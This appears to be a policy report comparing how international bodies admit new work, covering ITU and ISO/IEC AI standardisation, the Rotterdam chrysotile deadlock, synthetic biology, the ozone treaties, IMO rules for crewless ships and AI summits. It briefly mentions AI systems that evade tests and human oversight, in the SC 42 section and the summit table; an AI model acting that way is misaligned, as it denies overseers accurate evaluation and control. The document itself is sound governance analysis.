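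This scope limit still admits a wide range of AI work, because almost any AI system is a digital technology that runs over a network. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished ones. Some of this work bears on safety. One of ITU's study groups, the member committees that draft its standards, is working on security threats to AI agents and on ways to establish an agent's identity. Another has a new standard on monitoring machine-learning systems. ITU also runs preliminary projects beyond telecommunications, on AI in health care and food production.

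A standard for authenticating an AI agent on a network is plainly within ITU's remit, but some tests would be hard to fit in. For example, a government that disliked a proposed standard for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could object that the subject is outside ITU's remit, without discussing whether the test was any good.

ITU also does AI work assigned by others. It shares secretariat duties for the UN's scientific panel and for the Dialogue, which met alongside ITU's own AI summit in July 2026. Its staff can therefore help organise a discussion of AI and human rights without a change to ITU's remit. Funding also limits what ITU can do on AI. In 2025 it reviewed more than 100 of its AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or end, and it has asked for more money to support them.

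### How a study group takes on new work

ITU's study groups organise their work under "Questions", which are standing topics, and "work items", which are individual texts planned under a Question. A member proposes a new work item in a written contribution. Members include governments, as well as companies and other organisations that pay to take part. The proposer fills in a form listing the text's scope, its relation to existing standards and the members that will contribute to it. The group then discusses the proposal at a meeting and accepts it if there is consensus.

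A new Question goes through a similar process, with a further review by an advisory group that looks at the whole standards programme. Normally at least four members must commit to supporting the work, for instance by supplying an editor, which is less than ISO and IEC require.

Consensus also matters at the approval stage. ITU can approve a purely technical standard through a fast procedure, which begins with a four-week comment period. If a text has regulatory or policy implications, ITU uses a slower procedure in which it consults governments first and the final decision must be unopposed. Much of AI testing could fall under either procedure. A method for measuring a model's error rate looks technical, but adding the highest error rate a hospital should accept would start to make it look like regulation.

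ITU's sectors have adopted their own AI resolutions in the same way. In 2024 the standardization assembly in New Delhi adopted eight new resolutions, including one on AI, according to ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024). A year later Egypt proposed an AI resolution at ITU's development conference in Azerbaijan. Negotiations took more than ten days and 12 formal sessions as Egypt dealt with concerns from regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The site misleadingly calls the result a "binding recommendation". The resolution directs ITU's development arm to give technical help, mainly to poorer countries, and does not regulate AI.

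### The Doha conference

The 2026 ITU plenipotentiary met in Doha from 9 to 27 November. A state that wanted to widen ITU's remit in its constitution had to propose the amendment by 9 March. Other proposals were due by 9 July, with a firm cut-off on 19 October. In August, the Internet Society expected no changes to ITU's founding treaties.

That left resolutions, which states can use to give ITU new tasks without amending anything. Most proposals for them come through regional groups, and each group has a threshold of its own:

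- In Europe, at least 10 of the 46 members of the regional body should intend to co-sign a common proposal and no more than 6 should oppose it, according to Bird (2026), in *European Preparations for PP-26*. This is a guideline.
- In the group of mostly former Soviet states, more than half of the member administrations must support it, as RCC (2026), the group itself, explained.

A government can still submit a proposal on its own, but a proposal backed by a region has already survived some opposition. The European rule is easier to satisfy than consensus because six objectors can't block a proposal.

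AI was not among the first topics settled in the regional talks whose results are public. By the end of April the Europeans had agreed three common proposals, all to leave existing resolutions unchanged and none about AI. AI was still under discussion, and *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) lists it among more than a dozen policy topics. The Asia-Pacific group discussed Resolution 214, on AI, in Kuala Lumpur in June, but it was not among the 13 preliminary common proposals or the seven further candidates that the group's organisation reported from that meeting (APT, 2026). The group met again in August, so a proposal may have come later.

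ITU's policy forum in the Bahamas that September also did not take up AI as a separate subject. According to IT-Online's *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* (2026), participants adopted five non-binding opinions, on digital divides, the environment, resilience, space connectivity and innovation. An earlier forum in the series had dealt with emerging technologies such as AI.

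In Doha, 179 member states reached consensus on a set of priorities, with AI first in the published list. According to IT-Online, ITU is to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and good practice for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help developing countries build skills. The announcement shows the kind of AI work that every delegation could accept, but it reveals little about the negotiations because it names no state that tried to widen the remit and describes no proposal that failed.

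Most of that work fits the old remit. The standards are meant to improve ICTs, and the announced priorities do not give ITU authority over AI developers or the task of testing the most capable models. The phrase about "secure" use is looser because it is not tied to telecommunications, and a government that wants ITU to do more could try to use it to justify that. But delegates in a study group will argue from the resolutions, not the announcement, and in a resolution a qualifying phrase such as "within ITU's mandate" can matter more than the headline.

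Both sides of the dispute over ITU's remit have reasonable arguments. A narrow remit leaves room for bodies with more expertise in AI and makes it less likely that several organisations will write conflicting tests. It also keeps governments from turning technical work into political control, which is the Internet Society's main fear. The society points to 2012, when 89 ITU member states signed a revised telecommunications treaty in Dubai and 55 did not, partly because of provisions related to the internet. The case for a broader remit is that ITU gives every member state a seat, and a small country that cannot follow a dozen engineering groups may prefer one place where it has a voice. Keeping AI out of ITU also does not keep it away from politics, since people elsewhere will still decide which risks to test for.

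### The ISO/IEC ballot

SC 42's scope is artificial intelligence itself, so few AI subjects fall outside it. A proposal's hardest test is the ballot on a new work item. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, set out this ballot in several steps.

The process starts with a proposal, which can come from a national standards body, the committee's secretariat, another committee or an outside organisation with formal liaison status. The proposer states the standard's scope and purpose, explains the need for it, lists related documents and suggests a project leader. The proposer must also include at least an outline of the standard, though a draft is welcome. Before proposing a new management system standard, which sets out how an organisation should run its policies and processes, the proposer must write a justification study and have ISO's central technical board approve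 it.

The secretariat then sends the proposal to the committee's participating members, who normally have 12 weeks to vote. SC 42 has roughly 40 participating members. A no vote counts only if the member gives a reason. Observing members can comment but have no vote that counts.

The proposal must pass two thresholds. At least two thirds of the participating members that vote, not counting abstentions, must approve it. A minimum number of the members in favour must also commit to active work and name experts to do it. That minimum is four in a committee with up to 16 participating members and five in a larger one, such as SC 42. Some invented results for a committee of 40 show how the two thresholds work together.

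| Yes | No | Abstain | Members in favour that name experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Accepted, with 71% of the votes |
| 24 | 13 | 3 | 12 | Rejected, with 65% of the votes |
| 36 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Rejected for want of one more member with experts |
| 5 | 2 | 33 | 5 | Accepted, with 71% of the votes |

The third result would be a clear success in most diplomatic forums, but here it fails. The fourth is unlikely, but it shows how much a small, motivated group can do when everybody else is indifferent. No single country can stop a proposal under these rules. To block one, the United States or China would need allies, or would have to persuade enough supporters not to send experts.

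The expert rule has an exception. If a committee can document that only a very small number of members have the relevant knowledge, it can ask the technical board for permission to go ahead with fewer experts. That could matter for standards on the most advanced AI systems, since companies in very few countries build them. The people writing the standard would then come from those same few countries.

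The ballot measures support and commitment but gives little indication of whether the science is ready. ISO and IEC partly address this by offering documents that are weaker than a full standard. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a technical specification, which it must review within three years, or a technical report, which only gives information. In 2024, SC 42 published a technical report on safety functions that rely on AI. The Council of Europe did something similar when it chose a framework convention.

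### From proposal to publication: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known product, sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that follows it must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people and society, and keep checking whether its controls work. Because ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, its supporters had to produce the extra justification study.

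The committee accepted the project around 2020. Experts wrote working drafts, and the national members commented on a committee draft. The text went out for the enquiry vote around the end of 2022. All national members of ISO and IEC can vote at this stage, including those outside SC 42. To pass, a draft needs approval from two thirds of the committee's voting members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final vote followed in autumn 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December.

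The process took about three years, which is normal for ISO but rather long given how fast AI changes. After the members accepted the project and before they published the standard, ChatGPT came out and more than a hundred million people used it. The standard still applied well because it describes how to manage AI rather than how a particular kind of model works.

That generality also weakens ISO/IEC 42001 as a safety standard. Auditors can check whether a company assesses risks, but the standard sets no level of dangerous capability at which the company must stop. Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. The certificate is evidence that the company has a working process, but much weaker evidence that any given model is safe. When European standards bodies needed a quality management standard for the AI Act,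 they drafted a separate one rather than simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

More specific tests are harder to agree on. At ITU's July summit, a workshop discussed a study group's work on benchmarking, the use of common tests to compare AI systems. At the same event, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative to pool resources for evaluating large models, Tanner and colleagues report. Participants in their discussion wanted independent evaluators beyond the government-run AI safety institutes. If rival groups develop their own tests first, each will probably try to make its method the international standard, and the group with more experts to send will have an advantage. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), IEC head Philippe Metzger says consensus is already "much more difficult" in a more fragmented world.

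### Who is left out when entry depends on experts

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, so an employer or a national body has to cover their time and travel, often for years. A large AI company can easily afford this and has a good reason to do it, because its staff can help write the tests that the company will later have to pass. The experts are supposed to act in a personal capacity, but they will find it hard to set aside the interests of whoever pays them.

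A poorer country can join SC 42 and vote, but if it has no experts to send, its vote does not help a proposal reach the minimum of five members willing to provide them. Suppose 20 such countries want a standard for testing how well chatbots handle medical questions in languages with few speakers. They could cast half the committee's votes and still need five other members with specialists to spare. Wealthier members may have no objection to the standard but prefer to use their experts' time on something else. The proposal would then fail without any member being responsible for blocking it.

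Campaigners and independent safety researchers can work through their national standards body, if it accepts them, or through an organisation with liaison status, which can propose work and send experts. Those experts do not count towards the five, and the organisation has no vote. A research group that discovers a new way for AI systems to evade tests therefore needs several countries to support its proposal before work on a standard can begin. It may also have to buy the existing standards to learn what they require, because ISO and IEC sell most of theirs, while ITU provides most of its standards for free.

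ITU's reliance on remit does not guarantee a broad range of voices either. The AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU helped to launch in July 2026, includes heads of state, UN officials and technology executives, but no members from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, objected that civil society groups working with vulnerable people are often the quickest to hear about harm from AI. The commission writes no standards, but her argument applies more strongly to committees that do, because the people a system has harmed may be the only ones who know that a test measures the wrong thing, even when engineers can show that its results are repeatable.

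## Longer records: hazardous chemicals, synthetic biology, ozone and autonomous ships

Most of the bodies that now deal with AI are too new to show how their gates work over decades. Even the talks on autonomous weapons began only in 2014. But governments have used similar gates for other hazards and technologies, and four of those cases have gone far enough to judge: trade in hazardous chemicals, synthetic biology, the ozone layer, and ships that can sail without a crew.

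### How a chemical gets onto the Rotterdam list

Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 to regulate trade in dangerous chemicals and pesticides, and it now has 167 parties. The parties keep a list, called Annex III, of chemicals that require "prior informed consent" but are not banned under the convention. Each party states whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies follow that decision. A government with few toxicologists of its own can therefore find out what a chemical does and refuse it.

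A chemical normally gets onto the list in four steps:

1. A government bans or severely restricts the chemical to protect health or the environment, and notifies the convention's secretariat.
2. Once governments in at least two regions of the world have done this, the Chemical Review Committee, a group of 31 experts, checks their notifications against written criteria. One criterion is that the government based its decision on an evaluation of the risks under its own conditions.
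3. If the notifications pass, the committee drafts a guidance document for importers and recommends listing.
4. The conference of all the parties decides by consensus.

The consensus rule for the list, Annex III, is unusually rigid because it is part of the treaty. On paper, adding a pesticide to the list is harder than amending the treaty itself. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments*, an official summary of the procedure, parties can amend the treaty by a three-fourths vote if they fail to reach consensus. They cannot resort to a vote for Annex III.

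### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre that manufacturers mix into cement for roofs and pipes. The World Health Organization recognises it as a carcinogen. The other five forms of asbestos are already on the list, but chrysotile makes up nearly all the asbestos still traded.

The committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005, after reviewing bans and restrictions in Australia, Chile and Europe. In October 2006 the parties agreed by consensus that it met the criteria, but they could not agree to list it. The Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page gives the dates of eight more conferences up to 2023 that ended without agreement on listing, and the May 2025 conference was the tenth to do so.

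The objectors have changed a good deal over that time. Insurance Journal (2011) quoted a UN spokesman who named five of them that year. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists seven, apparently for 2013, and IndustriALL (2017), a federation of trade unions, lists six for 2017. Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025) list the 2025 objectors in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, a daily report on the negotiations.

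| Conference | Governments named as objecting |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

Some of these lists may be incomplete, but only Kyrgyzstan is on all of them. Canada, once a major exporter, dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines had stopped production. Iran objected in 2006 but spoke in favour of listing in 2025. Other countries took their place, so the number of objectors has hardly fallen. Belarus, for example, had only just joined the convention when it objected in 2025. Every new member of a consensus body gets a veto, so a long campaign to win over the original objectors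 may still end without a decision.

In 2025, Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the conference that no evidence shows chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe did not outright oppose listing it but wanted to wait for new evidence.

The criteria do not include a chemical's economic value. Delegates who signed the *Declaration on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2011) had already complained that the reasons for blocking "were not relevant to the criteria of the convention". They were right, but their complaint made no difference because the criteria bind only the experts, and a government can object at the final step for any reason.

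### What the deadlock has cost

The Australian Council of Trade Unions told the 2025 conference that asbestos-related disease kills more than 200,000 people a year. Nobody knows how many deaths a listing would have prevented in the 20 years since the recommendation, but the consensus rule is probably responsible for far fewer than the total for those years. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause disease, so most people dying now inhaled it before 2005. The figure also covers every form of asbestos, not only chrysotile. And because listing is not a ban, many countries would have kept importing chrysotile anyway.

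Still, the delay did harm that is easier to identify. For two decades, the convention has not required exporters to respect an importing country's refusal of chrysotile. Unions and the aid group Solidar Suisse also told delegates that the chrysotile lobby cites the failure to list the material as a sign that it can be used safely, and uses that failure to avoid health labels. If so, the failure to list chrysotile has helped the industry play down the kind of hazard the treaty was meant to publicize.

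The parties softened the effect a little in 2006 by encouraging each other to use and share the available information on chrysotile, and the secretariat has published what governments send in. But the delay has not improved the proposed rule. The committee finished its draft guidance for importers in February 2006, and the parties are still considering whether to list chrysotile on the same terms.

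Objectors have a better argument about some of the pesticides stalled on the same agenda. According to a draft report of the 2025 conference (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), Brazil said that private certification schemes automatically ban anything on the list, which would make a list meant only to inform buyers work as a blacklist. A representative speaking for a group of countries replied that a study had found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade. Observers added that the main certifiers already treat the blocked chemicals as hazardous. The evidence seems to favour the reply, but a farming country could reasonably worry about how buyers will use a list, whatever the treaty says.

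### The attempts to allow a vote

Governments that want chrysotile listed have tried several times to get around the consensus rule. The most obvious target was a passage on voting in the conference's rules of procedure, which has been in square brackets since the early meetings because it is disputed. In 2023 Canada and Colombia wanted to remove the brackets, but China thought other matters were more urgent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), a reporting service on environmental talks. The parties have since postponed the question to their next conference. Removing the brackets would not have been enough to get chrysotile listed, because the treaty itself requires consensus for listing.

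Twelve African countries therefore proposed in 2017 to let a three-quarters majority list a chemical, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. The idea came up again two years later, when 13 participants, including Russia and Zimbabwe, defended consensus, according to *The Rotterdam Convention 2019* (2019) by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group.

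In 2023 supporters proposed a more cautious design, a second list called Annex VIII for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference had failed to add to Annex III. According to a Rotterdam Convention brochure (2023), only countries that ratified the change would take part. These countries could list a chemical by a three-fourths vote, and only they would have to follow the consent procedure for it. Russia and Kazakhstan could have stayed out by not ratifying the change.

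Creating the annex still required an amendment to the treaty, and Nigeria called for a vote. Russia appealed twice against holding one. The parties rejected both appeals by secret ballot, which took several hours. In the final ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting (70%) supported the annex, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023). This was seven short of the 99 votes needed.

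Forty governments voted no in secret, several times as many as had ever openly opposed listing chrysotile. Some had reasons other than protecting asbestos. Saudi Arabia had told the conference that most parties in the Asia-Pacific region preferred consensus, and a government with no interest in asbestos may want to keep its veto in case the experts recommend listing a pesticide its farmers use. The result suggests that the few countries blamed at each conference have had more support for the consensus rule than the public debate implied.

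In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed the opposite kind of reform, which would have let the conference drop any item it had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. If the rule had applied from the start, chrysotile would have been off the agenda since 2011. Two pesticides would also have been dropped before the parties listed them in 2025, carbosulfan at the fifth conference to consider it and fenthion after ten years.

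The listing of fenthion is the best evidence that a consensus body can reverse its position. African farmers spray the pesticide on the quelea, a grain-eating bird, and a few governments had blocked its listing because they saw no good alternative. Allan and colleagues report that delegates in 2025 wondered whether fenthion was no longer commercially viable, so that listing it would not hurt anybody. An experienced observer replied that companies still make it and thought that technical help, including a webinar on other ways to control the birds, might have persuaded the governments that had objected. If the observer is right, such help can win over a government that lacks a substitute. It is less likely to work on a government that wants to keep selling the product, as Russia and Kazakhstan do with chrysotile.

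The backlog is growing despite these successes. The parties listed one of seven recommended chemicals in 2023 and two of ten in 2025. They have also begun to argue about the experts' part of the process. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes governments disputing that mercury, paraquat, iprodione and other chemicals met the criteria. In 2006, opponents of listing chrysotile conceded that it met the criteria, and campaigners have quoted the concession against them ever since. Later objectors may have wanted to avoid making the same concession.

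The chrysotile case is useful for AI mainly because weak evidence cannot explain the delay. Governments that hesitate over AI rules can say, often truthfully, that the evidence is thin. Doctors have known for generations that asbestos kills, and in the chrysotile case the experts applied the agreed test and every party accepted the result. A few governments still blocked the listing because their economies depended on the product. Better evidence about AI might settle some disputes, but a country whose companies or armed forces rely on the systems in question would still have that kind of motive to block rules.

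### Synthetic biology and the 2008 criteria

The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties and covers almost anything that affects living nature, so its scientific advisers receive more suggestions than they can study. In 2008 the parties adopted a procedure for "new and emerging issues" to keep the workload under control. It lists seven criteria:

- how relevant the issue is to the convention's objectives and existing work
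- whether there is new evidence of unexpected and significant effects on biodiversity
- how urgent the issue is, and how large its actual or potential effects are
- how far it has spread and how fast it could spread further
- whether there is evidence that tools to limit the damage are missing or scarce
- how much it affects human well-being
- how much it affects the economy, in ways that relate to biodiversity

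The parties gave these criteria no scores or weights, did not say whether an issue must meet all seven, and kept the final judgment for themselves.

Synthetic biology, a loose term for redesigning living things with engineering methods, was the first big test. The experts who later tried to define it called it "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology", which is broad enough to include both yeast that makes vanilla flavouring and mosquitoes engineered to wipe out their own species. The parties first took it up in 2010 and were still working on it in 2026, according to *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), an overview from EBSA, a European biosafety association.

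EcoNexus, a research group critical of genetic engineering, argued early on that synthetic biology qualified because no other intergovernmental body was dealing with its effects on land use and biodiversity. The convention on biological weapons covered only some of the security risks. Opponents mainly argued that most products of synthetic biology already fell under the biodiversity convention's protocol on genetically modified organisms, agreed in 2000. Both arguments can be correct, since a technique can be new while the organisms it produces fit an existing legal category.

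The criterion on evidence caused a deeper problem. It asks for new evidence of effects on biodiversity, which can hardly exist for organisms that have never left a laboratory, so a government that took it literally would wait for damage. This conflicted with the parties' repeated calls for governments to take a precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. Scott's *Framing and Responding to Scientific Uncertainties* describes precaution as a key tool of international environmental law for making decisions under such uncertainty.

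The parties never resolved this. They went on working instead.

| Year | The formal question | The work that went on anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parties invite information on synthetic biology | They urge precaution |
| 2012 | They ask the secretariat to review proposals against the criteria | They urge precaution again |
| 2014 | They await a "robust analysis" against the criteria | They set up an expert group and an online forum |
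| 2016 | The analysis is unfinished | They welcome the experts' working definition |
| 2018 | They recognise that the analysis is still needed | They agree on regular horizon scanning and conditions for gene drives |
| 2024 | The parties have no agreed answer under the criteria to point to | They adopt terms of reference for another expert group |

The conditions for gene drives are the most concrete result. A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to far more than half of its offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to consider releasing organisms with gene drives only after a scientifically sound risk assessment of each case, and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the consent of the indigenous peoples and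 local communities affected. A later paper for the convention's scientific advisers sets out those conditions and records that the analysis against the 2008 criteria was still incomplete.

The work continued without an answer to the entry question mostly because the answer had few consequences. Parties could agree to study a topic whether or not it counted as "new and emerging", and the label would not have given them any new powers. Opponents of new rules could tolerate expert groups and online forums as long as nobody was drafting a protocol. Supporters may also have preferred an open question to a formal no, which would have given opponents a reason to end the work.

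The delay has caused no identifiable environmental harm so far, and no government is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. But delegates and experts kept returning to the classification for most of a decade. One modest benefit was that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to regular horizon scanning in their 2018 decision, *Synthetic biology*. This is more useful than a yes or no answer about a field that will have changed by the next conference.

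AI resembles synthetic biology fairly closely here. Both are umbrella terms for techniques that change quickly, several bodies already cover parts of each, and some of the harms that worry experts most have not happened. The big difference is that AI can be deployed much faster. Researchers have to breed and test an organism with a gene drive, and usually need a government permit before releasing it, so the parties had time for a long debate. A company can announce a new AI model and offer it to millions of people on the same day.

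### The ozone treaties

By contrast, governments agreed on a treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals before the science was settled, and they designed it so that they could correct it later.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. For the next decade nobody could say how bad this would be. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, but at only 2% to 4% by 1984. A government that wanted to wait had a good argument, since the problem appeared to be shrinking as the models improved.

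In March 1985 governments nevertheless adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention, the form the Council of Europe later chose for AI. The parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange data and take appropriate measures, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which no model had predicted.

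Scientists did not yet know the cause of this ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Some suspected chlorine and others changes in the winds. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and the first findings, which came out two weeks after the protocol's adoption, pointed strongly to chlorine.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits were fairly weak. Richer countries had to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and developing countries got ten extra years. Atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising under those limits. Judged only on them, the protocol was the kind of premature rule that misses its target.

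The negotiators expected their initial limits to be wrong, so Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess them at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Three standing panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs. The third panel mattered more than one might expect because its members included engineers from the affected industries, who could say which uses of CFCs already had a substitute.

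The parties can act on these reports in two ways. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the limit on a chemical already covered requires only an "adjustment". If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as it has a majority among both the developing countries and the others. After about six months, it binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

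Within five years the parties had replaced the original target twice.

| Agreement | Limit on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels by the late 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the voting rule still matters. A government that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to bargain beforehand for something, such as a later deadline or money for its factories. Kazakhstan has no such reason at the Rotterdam conferences. Governments also had plenty to bargain with under the ozone treaties, including a fund that pays developing countries' conversion costs.

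Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored crops but also destroys ozone, allows a direct comparison of the two systems. The Montreal parties added it in 1992 and later agreed that richer countries would end most uses by 2005. In 2025 the Rotterdam parties considered the lesser step of listing it, and Russia and Iran refused. Some delegates argued that the Montreal Protocol already covered methyl bromide, so a second treaty would duplicate the work. That concern is reasonable, but the Montreal Protocol limits how much of the gas countries make and use, while the Rotterdam Convention gives importers information about what is arriving.

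The ozone treaties worked. Countries have ended about 99% of their production and use of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. In 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected most of the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040, and the Antarctic hole to recover by about 2066. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world that never regulated CFCs and found that it would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. This result comes from one model, but it shows how much could have depended on acting early.

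Even here, delay caused harm. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the protocol, and some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but world production later rose again. Acting early also had a drawback. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments did not agree to cut those until 2016. The replacement was still an improvement, because CFCs also warm the climate, and the parties could use the same protocol to cut hydrofluorocarbons.

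The case for copying this approach with AI is that governments would not have to agree on how dangerous the technology is. They could set a modest limit, appoint experts to review it and make it easy to tighten. But they would need something measurable to limit. CFCs were a few chemicals, made by a small number of companies, that inspectors could measure in tonnes. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the computing power used to train a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do but a poorer guide to the harm it might cause.

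The politics were also easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could hope to sell the substitutes, and no government thought refrigerants would decide the military balance. With AI, the most dangerous abilities are often close to the ones customers and armies want.

### Ships without crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is one of the few international bodies already writing detailed safety rules for a use of AI. Before drafting any rules, its members spent about three years reviewing what their existing treaties said about ships with little or no crew. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) dates the start of this "regulatory scoping exercise" to 2018, when the IMO's safety, legal and facilitation (port paperwork) committees each began reviewing the treaties in their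 own field. The safety committee finished in 2021.

The exercise used four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Who runs the ship |
|---|---|
| One | Seafarers on board, with some automated functions |
| Two | People at a remote location, with seafarers on board who can take over |
| Three | People at a remote location, with no seafarers on board |
| Four | The ship's own systems, which make decisions without a person |

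Volunteer governments then reviewed the treaties. For each provision and each degree of autonomy, they asked whether the provision prevented such a ship from operating, applied without difficulty, needed changing or clarifying, or did not apply. Where there was a problem, they asked whether an official interpretation, an amendment or a new instrument would solve it best.

The method turned a vague worry about autonomous ships into a list of legal questions. For example, a collision rule requires every ship to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and it was unclear whether cameras and microphones count on a ship with no crew. Many treaties give duties to the master, so lawyers needed to know whether an uncrewed ship has one. They also had to decide whether a person who steers a ship from an office is a seafarer, with the training and rights that go with the job. Several of these problems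 came up in many treaties, so the safety committee favoured one new code over dozens of separate amendments.

The committee adopted the code in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) describes it as goal-based, meaning it sets the level of safety a ship must achieve and lets designers choose much of the equipment. It covers navigation, remote operations centres, cybersecurity, fire safety, and search and rescue. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from the shore.

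The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships. Governments will try it out in what the IMO calls an experience-building phase, which the safety committee was due to begin designing at its December 2026 session. The IMO plans to develop a binding version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

The IMO can set a date so far ahead because of how governments amend its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. Two thirds of the parties voting in the safety committee can adopt a technical amendment. It then enters into force on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The dates can still slip when drafting takes longer than expected. In 2022 the committee planned a voluntary code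 for 2024 and binding rules for 2028, but the code has since been delayed by two years and the rules by four.

gCaptain, a shipping news site, calls the present timetable compressed by the standards of an industry that measures regulatory change in decades. By the standards of AI it is very slow. Fourteen years will have passed between the start of the scoping exercise and the first binding rules, if the IMO keeps to its plan.

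It is hard to find anyone harmed by the delay. Few ships sail without a crew, and those that do have needed experimental approval or special arrangements with individual governments. The delay probably burdened owners and developers most, since a ship that one government approves may not be accepted in another country's port. But they got a code that fits the rest of maritime law. The trial period has barely begun, so it is unknown whether the code also makes ships safer.

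A scoping exercise would be worth trying on other uses of AI that already have detailed international rules, such as civil aviation or medical devices. Those treaties also tend to be written on the assumption that a person is in charge, and experts could look for the places where that assumption fails. The method would help much less with the most capable general-purpose models, because governments have no comparable body of treaties to check. The IMO also had three years to study autonomous ships because deployment was slow. Flag states, the countries that register ships, decide whether a crewless ship may sail at all, whereas no government had to approve ChatGPT before its release.

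## Other routes when a forum is closed: summits, the Security Council, separate treaties and new organisations

Governments that wanted chrysotile on the Rotterdam list spent years trying to change the convention's voting rule. A government can also take a blocked issue to another body with different rules or members, which is known as forum shifting. Governments have taken AI to invitation-only summits and to the UN Security Council, and some campaigners want a separate treaty, like the one that banned landmines. In 2026 China founded its own AI organisation and agreed to direct talks with the United States. Moving to a new forum usually avoids the gate that blocked the issue, but the new forum has its own gates, which fewer people may control.

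### AI summits

An AI summit has no mandate, permanent members or rules of procedure. The host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and what goes into the draft declaration. A government that dislikes the declaration can refuse to sign it but can't stop the others from signing.

This makes summits fast. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first one in June 2023, and less than five months later 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park. The summit focused on the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models because Sunak wanted to discuss them. He also invited China, despite criticism from within his party, and China signed.

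Three more summits followed, and each host changed the subject a little.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight; a promise to work on thresholds for severe risk |
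| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | No mention of catastrophic harm or thresholds; praise for the two earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No mention of catastrophic harm; secure and trustworthy AI through largely voluntary measures |

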